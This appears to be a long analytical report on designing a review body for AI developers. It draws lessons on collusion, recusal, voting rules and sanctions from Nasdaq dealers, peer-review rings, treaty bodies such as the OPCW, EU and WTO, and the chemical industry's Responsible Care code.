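The government found no evidence that all the dealers had ever met and made an explicit agreement. The average Nasdaq stock had 11 market makers, and some had more than 50. But quotes carried the dealers' names and changed throughout the day, so the others could spot an offender and respond within minutes. The frequency and visibility of the quotes seem to have made up for the large number of dealers.

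Not everyone accepted that the dealers had colluded. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* attributes the pattern to preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whether or not that dealer posted the best price, so quoting a better price wins little extra business. This may partly explain the wide spreads, but it cannot easily explain why dealers changed their habits overnight after a newspaper story, or why they made the telephone calls.

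The NASD had known about the convention for years. According to the SEC, its Trading Committee discussed it in June 1990, and one member described the convention as an "ethic". The committee, made up largely of market makers, decided that a trade association should deal with it. In 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo describing the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads. The memo went to the NASD's top management, which did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz published their study, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit them.

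Market makers could also stop disciplinary cases before they began, because NASD staff needed permission from a committee of members to bring one. Firms could therefore protect one another without voting on guilt. From 1991 to 1994, the NASD brought only six formal actions against its larger member firms for refusing to trade at their own posted prices. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned.

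The NASD was much tougher on firms that made heavy use of its Small Order Execution System (SOES), which automatically filled small customers' orders at the market makers' posted prices. Market makers disliked these firms. The NASD listed a telephone number for reporting SOES violations and carried out special inspections. In New York, a committee drawn largely from market-making firms pressed for close scrutiny of applicants likely to trade through SOES. This delayed some applications substantially, and some applicants had to accept restrictions that the NASD's rules did not authorise. The SEC criticised the imbalance in treatment, without saying whether any particular case against a SOES firm was justified.

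The affair is a good test of Thomas's claim. SOES firms benefited from enforcement of the rule on posted prices, and in 1994 they filed several thousand complaints under it. An NASD committee excluded most of them, using criteria that conflicted with the rule. As Thomas predicts, some companies wanted enforcement, but they didn't control the committee.

Until April 1996 the NASD's by-laws guaranteed member firms a majority on its board. The new plan that the NASD filed with the SEC called for a board of nine to 13 governors, most from outside the industry, though only two had to be public governors. The NASD also moved its regulatory work into a subsidiary separate from the stock market. Under the settlement with the SEC, member committees lost their power to veto cases and professional hearing officers took charge of disciplinary hearings, but industry members kept the majority on each hearing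 panel. A later audit under the settlement found that the NASD still had too few public directors, and that it counted outside directors of brokerage firms as members of the public.

### Reviewer rings in computer science

People who hardly know one another also trade leniency. Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which may accept only 15% to 25% of the papers they receive. Reviewers bid for the papers they feel qualified to judge and are not supposed to know who wrote them. In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described groups of authors who told one another the titles of their papers, hid their connections, bid to review each other's work and praised it. Some sent threatening messages to honest reviewers. Three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such rings, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers plot promotions using conference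 collusion rings*.

Hiding authors' names did not prevent collusion in peer review, because authors could tell their friends which papers were theirs. When reviewers were allowed to choose their papers, they could easily pick their friends' work. An AI review body that let its members volunteer for cases would have the same weakness.

A conference can assign papers in a way that makes favours harder to return. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to avoid cycles, in which A reviews B's paper, B reviews C's and C reviews A's. Finding an assignment without cycles can be very hard. But the paper shows that assignments without short cycles always exist in some realistic settings, and it gives a fast method that finds good ones in practice.

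If each of a few AI developers reviewed another, the reviews would have to form at least one cycle, because a chain that runs from each developer to the one it reviews must eventually return to a developer already in the chain. With six developers, the best arrangement is a single ring of six, so that no company reviews its own reviewer. To remove the ring, at least one developer would have to stop reviewing the others.

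### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

A developer can also make a deal with the person who checks its evidence. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). An owner employs a worker and a supervisor, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof that the job is easier than the worker admits. The supervisor can hide this proof but cannot forge it. The worker earns more if the proof stays hidden, so the worker may pay the supervisor to keep quiet.

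Tirole found that the owner can prevent the bribe by paying the supervisor at least as much for revealing the proof as the worker would pay to conceal it. This is expensive, so the owner also changes the worker's contract to reduce the gain from concealment, even though the worker then has less reason to work hard.

In AI oversight, the public corresponds to the owner, the developer to the worker and an evaluator to the supervisor. If proof of a failed safeguard would cost a developer $60 million, the developer would pay up to that much to hide it. The bribe could be a consulting contract or a promise of a job. No review body could offer its evaluators $60 million for each honest report, but it could reduce the amount at stake by ordering a small correction after an early finding and reserving long suspensions for companies that ignore the order. In later work by Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont,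 a bribe can be worth less to the recipient than it costs the payer. If strict rules on gifts and later jobs mean that an evaluator gets only ten cents of benefit from every dollar a developer spends, a reward of $6 million would be enough to match a $60 million bribe.

The model assumes that nobody can forge proof. AI evaluators choose their own tests and often have to interpret the results, so a large reward for finding violations could tempt them to exaggerate. A rival could exploit the same reward by making weak accusations.

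### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those that fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal whatever their effects. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

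A promise by several developers to slow down their work could count as a limit on output, and a safety motive would probably not make it legal. The companies would face less legal risk if they paid for joint safety research while each set its own timetable. Jointly excluding a rival carries a similar risk. In the steel conduit case, the Supreme Court said that competitors may set private standards together only on the understanding that they do so in a nonpartisan way. A body like SAFA, which its founders plan to run without government oversight, would therefore need a fair procedure and good evidence before it kept a competitor's model off the market.

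In 1978 the Court also rejected a safety defence outright, ruling that a society of engineers could not justify its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that such bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous work. An expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) suggests that the ruling may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. A review body would do better to argue that its tests improve competition, for example by giving customers reliable information.

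The existing safe harbours for cooperation cover only part of what a review body would do. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits the damages owed by partners who notify the government. Since 2004 it has also covered organisations that develop standards through open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part in them. A body controlled by three developers might not count as balanced, and even if it did, the developers themselves would still be exposed to antitrust liability.

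In a 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reassured companies about the antitrust risk of sharing technical information on cyber threats. The statement would be a useful model for sharing news of a dangerous flaw, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that it does not settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of their work or their release dates. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026.

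By October 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to work on safety (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies feared that even a limited waiver would strengthen the largest developers (PYMNTS, *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

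Most of the experts on the Chamber's panel opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a company's proposed arrangement. The letter may persuade a court, but it does not stop customers or competitors from suing. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* reports that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in September 2026, accusing the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

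An exemption passed by Congress could block antitrust lawsuits. Thomas writes that FINRA can coordinate standards among rival firms without antitrust liability because Congress has put its structure into law. He wants similar protection for an AI body. He suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which provides a defence against antitrust claims. The act requires the Attorney General to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose.

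Government sponsorship does not prevent collusion. The SEC had supervised the NASD for decades before the odd-eighths affair. An exemption should therefore cover specific acts, such as sharing test results or enforcing a standard that the supervising agency has approved. Vote trading and retaliation against other members should stay illegal.

### Making deals harder to keep

Secret votes make it harder for developers to punish a member that votes against them. The closest evidence comes from Nasdaq, where quotes on the main screen carried dealers' names. Dealers who avoided eighths on that screen still traded in eighths with one another on a separate system, Instinet. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) predicted that dealers would use odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, because others could not retaliate. Their results matched the prediction.

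Secrets are harder to keep on a small board than in a stock market. If a board with seven independents publishes a vote of eight to four for a fine, the count reveals that at least one developer supported it. With only five developers voting, a random guess at which one did would be right often enough to deter the member in the earlier example from supporting a fine. The board would therefore have to withhold the count and announce only whether the fine had passed. Publishing the votes two years later would not help much, because future leniency would still be worth about $74 million.

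Secret voting prevents the public from seeing whether a developer always votes to protect the industry. Researchers could study how financial ties affect FDA advisers' votes only because those votes were public. As a compromise, an AI body could publish its reasons for each decision and, once a year, the vote totals for developer members and for independent members. An employer could not check how its representative had voted, which would make it safer for the representative to vote honestly.

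Random panels work best against deals between particular members. If a body draws five reviewers from a pool of 60, each has only a one-in-12 chance of sitting on a given later case, so a promised favour is worth little. Random selection does not help against an understanding shared by the whole industry, since any developer on the panel would be part of it. Drawing lots from a small board can also turn a minority of developers into a majority. If the accused developer leaves a 13-seat board, and five of the 12 remaining members are developers, a random panel of five will have a developer majority in 31% of cases. Random selection may also leave out the member who best understands a technical problem.

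A fixed number of outside members on every panel prevents such accidental majorities. On a panel of four outside members and one developer, with three votes needed for a penalty, the developer's vote matters only if the outside members split evenly. If each outside member judges correctly 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they split evenly in about 26% of cases. The body would need enough outside members who could understand the evidence and spare the time.

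Rewards for reporting a deal make it more profitable to break it. In the earlier example, a company that could earn $5 million by voting for a fine would need a reward of more than $106 million to abandon the understanding. Paying individual employees would be much cheaper, because they personally gain far less from the leniency their company would receive in future. But in many cases there would be no message or meeting to report, only a habit of voting no. Rewards might also make members afraid to discuss a case frankly, and rivals could use false reports to damage one another. The body should therefore pay only when it can confirm a report with other evidence, and should penalise anyone who knowingly makes a false one.

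## What happened when treaty bodies voted on their own members

Governments have voted on one another's conduct in treaty bodies for decades. These bodies usually have no independent voting members, so every country that judges a case could be accused in the next. Allies protect one another, as rival developers might, and several treaties contain rules meant to prevent this.

### Syria loses its vote

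The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces a treaty with 193 member states. In April 2020 its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. The OPCW then held two votes under different rules.

The first was in the 41-member Executive Council. Under *Article VIII* of the treaty, the Council needs two-thirds of all its members for a decision of substance, which is 28 votes however many abstain. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. The vote was 29 to 3 with nine abstentions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Condemns Syrian Regime over Sarin Attacks*. Only Russia, China and Iran voted against, but the motion would have failed if two of the members that voted yes had abstained.

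Syria did not comply, and the case went to the Conference, where every member state has a vote. Before a vote, the chair must allow 24 hours for a last attempt at consensus. The Conference then needs two-thirds of members "present and voting". Under the OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013), only yes and no votes count. On 21 April 2021, 87 states voted to suspend Syria's rights, 15 voted against and 34 abstained.

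*Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on the disarmament blog The Trench, puts support for the motion at 85%. But the 87 states that voted for it were 64% of the 136 that took part. If abstentions had counted, the motion would have fallen four votes short. Because they didn't, 29 of the 34 abstaining states would have had to vote no to defeat it. Eight of the abstaining states, including India and South Africa, had voted in 2018 against creating the team that investigated the attacks. When abstentions don't count, governments like these can stop defending an ally without condemning it.

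Syria voted on its own case, as Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* records, but its vote didn't change the outcome. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the text of the decision, took away Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office. This was the first suspension since the OPCW began work in 1997, and it came four years after the chemical attacks. The treaty doesn't allow expulsion, and Syria still had to declare and destroy its weapons.

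Syria's allies had also tried to stop the case at earlier stages. After a joint OPCW-UN investigation blamed Syria for a sarin attack, Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council in November 2017 to end the investigation's mandate. Other states then took the work to the OPCW, where no state has a veto and one-third of the members can force a special session. At such a session in June 2018, the Conference voted 82 to 24 to create its own investigation team.

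The team then needed funding. *India's two Explanations of Vote* (Embassy of India, 2018) reports that the Conference adopted that year's budget by 99 votes to 27. With 126 states voting, opponents would have needed 43 votes to block it, whereas under a consensus rule a single state could have done so. FDD (2020), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Russia, describes repeated attempts by Russia and its allies to hold up budgets, agendas and work programmes.

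The suspension didn't make Bashar al-Assad's government comply. That government fell in December 2024, and its successors opened sites and records to inspectors. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would get its rights back once the OPCW's director-general reported that Syria had met all the demands. But the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the Council decide, "taking into account any progress made". The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, when 19 of the 26 issues OPCW staff had raised were still unresolved, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

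This was probably sensible, since the new government was cooperating, but it shows that members can relax a condition they set. A review body that suspends a developer until it repairs a safeguard will face similar pressure to accept a partial repair. The body could at least require its staff to publish a list of the unfinished work before any vote to lift the suspension.

### Hungary and Poland in the European Union

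Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union deals with member states that breach the Union's basic values, such as the rule of law. It has three stages, and the accused state cannot vote at any of them.

| Stage | Votes needed, with 26 other states | States that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of a clear risk of a serious breach | Four-fifths, or 21 | 6 |
| Finding of a serious and persistent breach | All, though abstentions do not block | 1 |
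| Suspending rights, including the vote | 72% of the states (19), with 65% of their population | 8, or fewer if they are large |

The European Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened one against Hungary in September 2018. The two governments promised to protect each other. Neither could vote on its own case, but each could block the second finding against the other with its single vote. Some legal scholars proposed barring both governments from both votes, but the treaty excludes only the state whose case is being decided.

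The Parliament's vote to open Hungary's case raised the same question about abstentions as the Syrian one. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and 448 members voted in favour, 197 voted against and 48 abstained. The Parliament didn't count the abstentions, so the motion passed with 69% support. Counting them would have lowered support to just under 65%, and the motion would have failed. Hungary sued, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the Parliament had been right to leave them out.

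After that, the ministers of the other states only held hearings. European Movement Ireland (2025) counted eight by May 2025, and Agence Europe's *"Hungary continues to reject concerns", laments Marie Bjerre* reports a ninth that October. The ministers never voted even on the first finding, which Poland could not have blocked alone. They may have doubted that they had 21 votes, or seen little point in starting a process that would stop at the next stage.

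Elections did more than Article 7 to resolve both cases. The Commission closed Poland's case in May 2024, after a new government began restoring the independence of the courts. The change of government removed Hungary's main protector against sanctions, although Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, had by then promised to block them too. In April 2026, Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán after 16 years in power.

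The EU also put pressure on Hungary by withholding money. Under a regulation in force since 2021, a qualified majority of states can suspend funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget, so a single ally of Hungary cannot block the decision. The states suspended €6.3 billion for Hungary in December 2022, and by early 2026 about €18 billion was blocked under this and related rules. tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reports that Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian opponent of Orbán in the Parliament, argues that the loss of funds brought his government down. The timing is consistent with her argument but doesn't prove it.

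Hungary's case is still open. The Commission cannot end it, because the Parliament started it, as a commissioner pointed out in Европейская правда's *В ЕК напомнили, что не могут сами прекратить процедуру против Венгрии* (2026). Closing it requires the same two-thirds majority that made it hard to open, which is 480 votes if all 719 members of the Parliament vote. The centre-right group that includes Hungary's new governing party has 184 members, and groups further right, which always opposed the case, have almost 200, according to LB.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026). Together they are about 100 votes short. tportal reports that in a debate on 24 November the socialists, liberals and greens thought it too early to stop, and that a vote is expected in December.

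### The UN Charter's duty to abstain

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter contains one of the oldest recusal rules in international politics. A substantive decision of the 15-member Security Council needs nine votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. But in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". This rule also binds permanent members, so they cannot veto such decisions when they are parties to the dispute. It does not apply to decisions under the Charter's enforcement chapter, such as sanctions or the use of force.

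States followed the rule in the early years. In 1947 Britain did not vote on its dispute with Albania over mines that had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel. The last example lawyers usually cite is from 1960, when Argentina did not vote on its complaint that Israeli agents had abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory. Since then, states have mostly ignored the rule. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution, supported by 11 members, that deplored its invasion of Ukraine. Norway objected that Russia should have abstained, but the veto stood.

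The Charter doesn't specify who decides whether a conflict is a "dispute", which states are parties to it, or which chapter a resolution falls under. If the Council's members decide, the accused state and its allies take part. Permanent members also have little reason to enforce the rule against one another, since each may later want to use its own veto. A company's duty to recuse itself could go unenforced in the same way if the board ruled on each recusal. Having an outside ethics officer rule instead would help, and any vote cast in breach of the duty should be void.

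Even if every state complied fully, an accused state's allies could still vote. Russia, for example, ended the joint investigation in Syria, although it was not the state accused of using sarin.

### How a reverse voting rule works

Under a reverse voting rule, a proposed penalty stands, even if nobody votes for it, unless members collect the required number of votes against it before a deadline. An expert office or a panel usually proposes the penalty.

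The table applies both kinds of rule to the earlier board of seven independents and six developers, with thresholds calculated from all 13 seats.

| Rule for a fine | Yes votes needed | Members who can stop it | An abstention helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, two-thirds | 9 | 5 | The accused |
| Ordinary, simple majority | 7 | 7 | The accused |
| Reverse, stopped by a majority | 0 | 7 | The side that wants the fine |
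| Reverse, stopped by two-thirds | 0 | 9 | The side that wants the fine |
| Reverse, stopped only by unanimity | 0 | 13 | The side that wants the fine |

Seven members can stop the fine under both simple-majority rules, but absences have opposite effects. Suppose two independents are ill and the other five support a fine. The fine fails under the ordinary rule because it has only five of the seven votes it needs. It stands under the reverse rule because the six developers are one vote short of stopping it.

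A reverse rule also makes it harder to correct a bad proposal. If the staff have misread a test, a wrongly accused company must persuade seven or nine members to vote against the proposal. Under the ordinary two-thirds rule, it would need only five to withhold their support. The body would need a good appeal procedure and would have to choose the people who propose penalties as carefully as it chooses the board.

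Some penalties apply without any member having to propose them. An OPCW member that owes two full years of contributions automatically loses its vote, unless the Conference decides that the reason is beyond the member's control. This works because anyone can check whether a state has paid. A review body could also set an automatic penalty for missing an incident report deadline, but not for cases where people disagree about whether a safety case is convincing.

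### The World Trade Organization's missing judges

World trade law reversed its rule for accepting rulings in 1995. Under the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a panel of experts heard a complaint, but its report took effect only if all the members accepted it, so the losing country could veto the ruling.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed this. Its members adopt a panel's report unless they agree by consensus to reject it. The winning country would have to join that consensus, so rejection is almost impossible. The same rule applies to adopting appeal rulings, creating panels and authorizing retaliation against a country that ignores a ruling.

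Appointments stayed under the ordinary consensus rule. The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven members serving four-year terms, with three hearing each appeal. In 2016 the United States blocked one member's reappointment, and from 2017 it blocked every new appointment. It complained that the Appellate Body went beyond the text of the agreements, treated its own rulings as binding precedents and missed its 90-day deadline. Other governments shared some of these concerns but wanted to fill the seats. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three members ended, leaving too few to hear new appeals.

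This gave losing countries their veto back. Under the WTO's rules, members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a body without judges stays pending indefinitely. Indonesia made such an appeal in December 2022, after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. The United States did the same a month later in cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs.

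The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The arrangement works well for countries that accept it, but the United States has not joined.

### A fine of zero for Spain and Portugal

The EU added reverse voting to its budget rules after governments had protected one another. In November 2003 the Commission wanted to step up proceedings against France and Germany, which had run excessive deficits. It needed a qualified majority of finance ministers and didn't get one, partly because some ministers expected their own countries to run excessive deficits.

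Under rules in place since 2011, when a country that uses the euro fails to act on its deficit, the Commission recommends a fine, normally 0.2% of the country's annual output. The accused country has no vote on the fine. It takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers from the other euro countries rejects it within ten days, so a few friendly governments cannot stop it.

In July 2016 the finance ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action. The normal fines would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked for leniency, and the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the difficult economy and the two governments' reforms. No majority opposed the recommendation, so the fines were set at zero.

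The reverse rule worked as written and protected the Commission's proposal from the ministers, but the Commission had proposed no penalty. A finance minister who wanted to help a neighbour could now lobby the Commission before it made its recommendation. Leniency may have been the right economic policy in 2016, since a large fine would have made both deficits worse, but a voting rule cannot make a penalty credible if the penalty is too severe to use.

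EU governments have also rejected reverse voting where it would take more control from them. In 2018 the Commission proposed it for the regulation later used to cut Hungary's funds, but the final version requires a qualified majority in favour.

### Blocking before and after the verdict

Members that cannot vote down a verdict may still be able to prevent it or avoid its consequences. Russia ended an investigation's mandate, the United States left an appeals body without judges, and Spain and Portugal persuaded the Commission to recommend no fine. Market makers at the NASD could do much the same in disciplinary cases.

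Opening a case may be the easiest decision to block, because members need only do nothing. The chemical weapons treaty reverses this default. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Council, or 31 of 41 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. This makes an inspection very hard to block, but no state requested one in the treaty's first 28 years. Governments may have feared retaliation, or looking foolish if inspectors found nothing.

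The rules of an AI review body should therefore specify what happens at each stage if its members disagree or do nothing. Its staff, or any three independent members, could have the right to open a case. Last year's budget could continue, adjusted for inflation, until the board agreed on a new one. Board members and appeal judges could stay in office until their successors took over. The rules could set a minimum penalty for each kind of violation and allow it to be waived only by a public vote with stated reasons.

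Under these defaults, staff who can open cases freely may open weak ones, and judges who stay on without reappointment may serve years longer than intended. The United States complained about judges who finished cases after their terms ended. A limit of one extra year, followed by an appointment from outside the body, would deal with most of this.

### A veto in a draft treaty on superintelligence

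In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a full treaty that repeats several of these weaknesses. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which a company would have to join Google's proposed regulator, and would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

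Under Article III of the draft, a technical body led by a director-general would carry out the treaty and propose changes to its limits. An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would appoint the director-general, adopt the budget and approve surprise inspections. All of the Council's "proactive" decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto any decision by the technical body.

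In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the limits on training, on unmonitored groups of chips or on research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, with each member again holding a veto. The draft does not settle whether a member could veto the change within the 30 days.

Scher and colleagues give practical reasons for this design. No agreement would work without both countries, and neither is likely to accept limits that the other could impose on it. A small Council can change the rules faster than a conference of every member state, and a technical body can react before diplomats finish negotiating. The two governments would also keep their own intelligence services watching for violations. If the Council failed to act, they could still turn to sanctions or stronger measures.

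The effect of a veto depends on what happens in a deadlock. Training runs in the monitored range need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so training doesn't start if they disagree. Once a run has begun, the technical body can order a pause if it sees dangerous abilities, but the country where the run is taking place could veto that order. Article III also makes no exception for a Council member accused of breaking the treaty. As written, China and the United States could each refuse consent to a surprise inspection on their own territory.

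A deadlock over the training limits would keep the existing ones, but these would become less strict in effect as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model as capable as one that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. The treaty's ban on some kinds of research is meant to slow this down. If the ban failed, a country that wanted weaker rules could get them by vetoing every reduction in the limit.

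Appointments and budgets have the same problem as at the WTO. The director-general serves for four years, and Article III provides no substitute if the two governments cannot agree on a successor. It also has no provision for funding the technical body without an agreed budget.

Scher and colleagues answer many objections to their plan, including its cost, the surveillance it requires and the lack of political will, but not the objection that the Council could deadlock. The usual remedies work poorly in a body of two. If the accused country had to step aside, its main rival would be the only judge. Under a reverse rule, an emergency change would stand unless both countries rejected it. A director-general could then bind a superpower against its will, so Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to sign.

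Smaller changes might be acceptable. An emergency limit could last six months instead of 30 days, which would give the two governments time to negotiate. The director-general could stay in office until a successor is chosen, and the previous budget could roll over. For surprise inspections only, the Council could adopt the chemical weapons rule and add several other countries as voters. Each superpower would lose some control over who visits its data centres but would be more likely to catch violations by the other.

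### Where states and companies differ

No higher authority can reliably force a government to obey a treaty body, but a government can force a company to obey a review body, at least when a law supports that body. Losing a vote in The Hague did little harm to Assad, while a developer barred from the American market could lose most of its sales. Sanctions on companies can therefore be much stronger, and members may fight harder to stop them.

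A voluntary body such as the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be closer to a treaty. A member facing a penalty could threaten to leave, as a state can threaten to leave a treaty, and the others might prefer a lenient decision to losing a large company and its fees.

Governments also trade favours across many subjects. Hungary could help Poland over its courts and ask for support on migration or farm payments in return. Developers have fewer subjects on which to trade favours, but they have more to gain when a rival is punished. States rarely profit so directly from a sanction against another state, so treaty bodies offer little evidence about the risk that rivals will punish a developer too harshly.

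Delay also matters more for AI. The Syrian case took four years from the attacks to the suspension, and Hungary's has been open for eight. An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a developer could make a ruling pointless by delaying it a few months.

The largest difference is that an AI review body can give votes to people who represent no member. Poland and Hungary could shield each other because every vote belonged to a government. If seven independents can decide a case by themselves, two developers cannot shield each other unless the rules give them a veto elsewhere, for example over the budget or the independents' reappointment.

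## Sanctions in industry bodies, and the regulator behind them

Even if seven independent members can decide a case by themselves, they need a penalty that fits it. If they can choose only between a warning letter and a ban on sales, most offenders will probably get the letter, just as Spain and Portugal got fines of zero when the normal fines looked too harsh. A review body therefore needs sanctions of varying severity, each with its own decision-maker, threshold and deadline.

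### From a private warning to expulsion

The ladder below is one possibility for the board of seven independents and six developers, if only the independents vote on individual cases.

| Sanction | Who decides | How soon | Can the body undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Staff | Days | Yes |
| Extra tests or closer monitoring | Staff, or four independents if the company objects | Days | Mostly, though the company loses time |
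| Published finding | Four independents, after the company has replied | Weeks | Partly, since a correction reaches fewer people |
| Fine | Five independents | Months | Yes, by repaying it with interest |
| Loss of certification | Five independents | Weeks | Partly, since customers may not return |
| Provisional suspension of a model | Two of three independents on call | Hours | Mostly, if it is short |
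| Lasting suspension | Five independents, or six for a very long one | Two weeks after a provisional one | Partly |
| Expulsion | Six independents and the supervising agency | Months | Hardly |

A fine can wait for months, because the company will still have the money. An order for more tests has to come within days if the model goes on sale next week, so staff should be able to issue it without calling a meeting. Publishing a finding is hard to undo, even though it looks like a mild sanction. If a developer loses a bank's business over a mistaken report, a correction may not win it back.

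The right size for a fine depends on what share of violations the body discovers. If skipping a test earns a developer $30 million in early sales, and the body catches one such violation in four, the fine must exceed $120 million to make skipping unprofitable on average. Independents may hesitate to impose so large a fine for one missing test. If the body caught three in four, a fine just over $40 million would be enough.

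A suspension works only on a model that its developer still controls. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. For open-weight models, the body has to act before release. Hospitals and other customers may depend on a model, so a suspension could cover only the dangerous uses or give customers time to return to an older version.

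### Suspending a model before the facts are settled

A provisional suspension involves a narrower decision than a penalty does. If someone uses a model to break into a bank's computers, engineers might need two weeks to find out whether the model's safeguards failed or the intruder had stolen an employee's access. Until then, the independents only have to decide whether the model should stay on sale.

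If two weeks off the market would cost $40 million, and a model with broken safeguards would do $1 billion of damage in that time, a suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the safeguards are broken is above 4%. A fine or a long ban should require much stronger evidence, because the delay no longer provides information.

The lower standard of proof is one reason to require fewer votes, and speed is another, since three people are easier to assemble at night than seven. With independents as accurate as in the earlier examples, requiring two votes out of three would suspend 78% of dangerous models but wrongly suspend 22% of safe ones. Requiring five out of seven would suspend 65% of dangerous models and 3% of safe ones.

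The rules can limit how long those mistakes last. A provisional suspension could lapse after 14 days unless five of the seven independents voted to extend it. About 3% of safe models would then stay off the market for more than 14 days. The true share would probably be lower, since the independents would have the engineers' findings by then. The body should not be able to renew the order on the same evidence. The 14 days should also stop running while the company withholds its records, because otherwise the company could wait for the order to expire.

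### When expulsion frees the offender

Brokerage firms fear expulsion from FINRA because they cannot deal with the public without belonging to it. A developer could leave a voluntary body like SAFA and keep selling its models. It would lose a badge and perhaps a seat, but it would also stop paying fees, submitting safety cases and answering questions. The other members would no longer see its safety work when they had most reason to worry about it.

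The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem. When Syria lost its vote, it kept all its duties. A voluntary body could get a similar result by contract. When joining, each developer would agree to accept tests for two years after it left, and would deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if it refused them. Companies that expected to break the rules might never sign, but those that did could not escape a penalty by resigning the day before the vote.

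### Responsible Care

The US chemical industry tried to regulate itself with hardly any sanctions. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and during the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created the Responsible Care code and required all its members to adopt it.

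The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. It required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders, but it never did in the code's first decade.

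King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the code worked. They used a federal register of toxic emissions covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. They measured how far each plant was above or below that level and how the gap changed from year to year.

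Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the code existed.

There is stronger evidence that the code failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed their improvement. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

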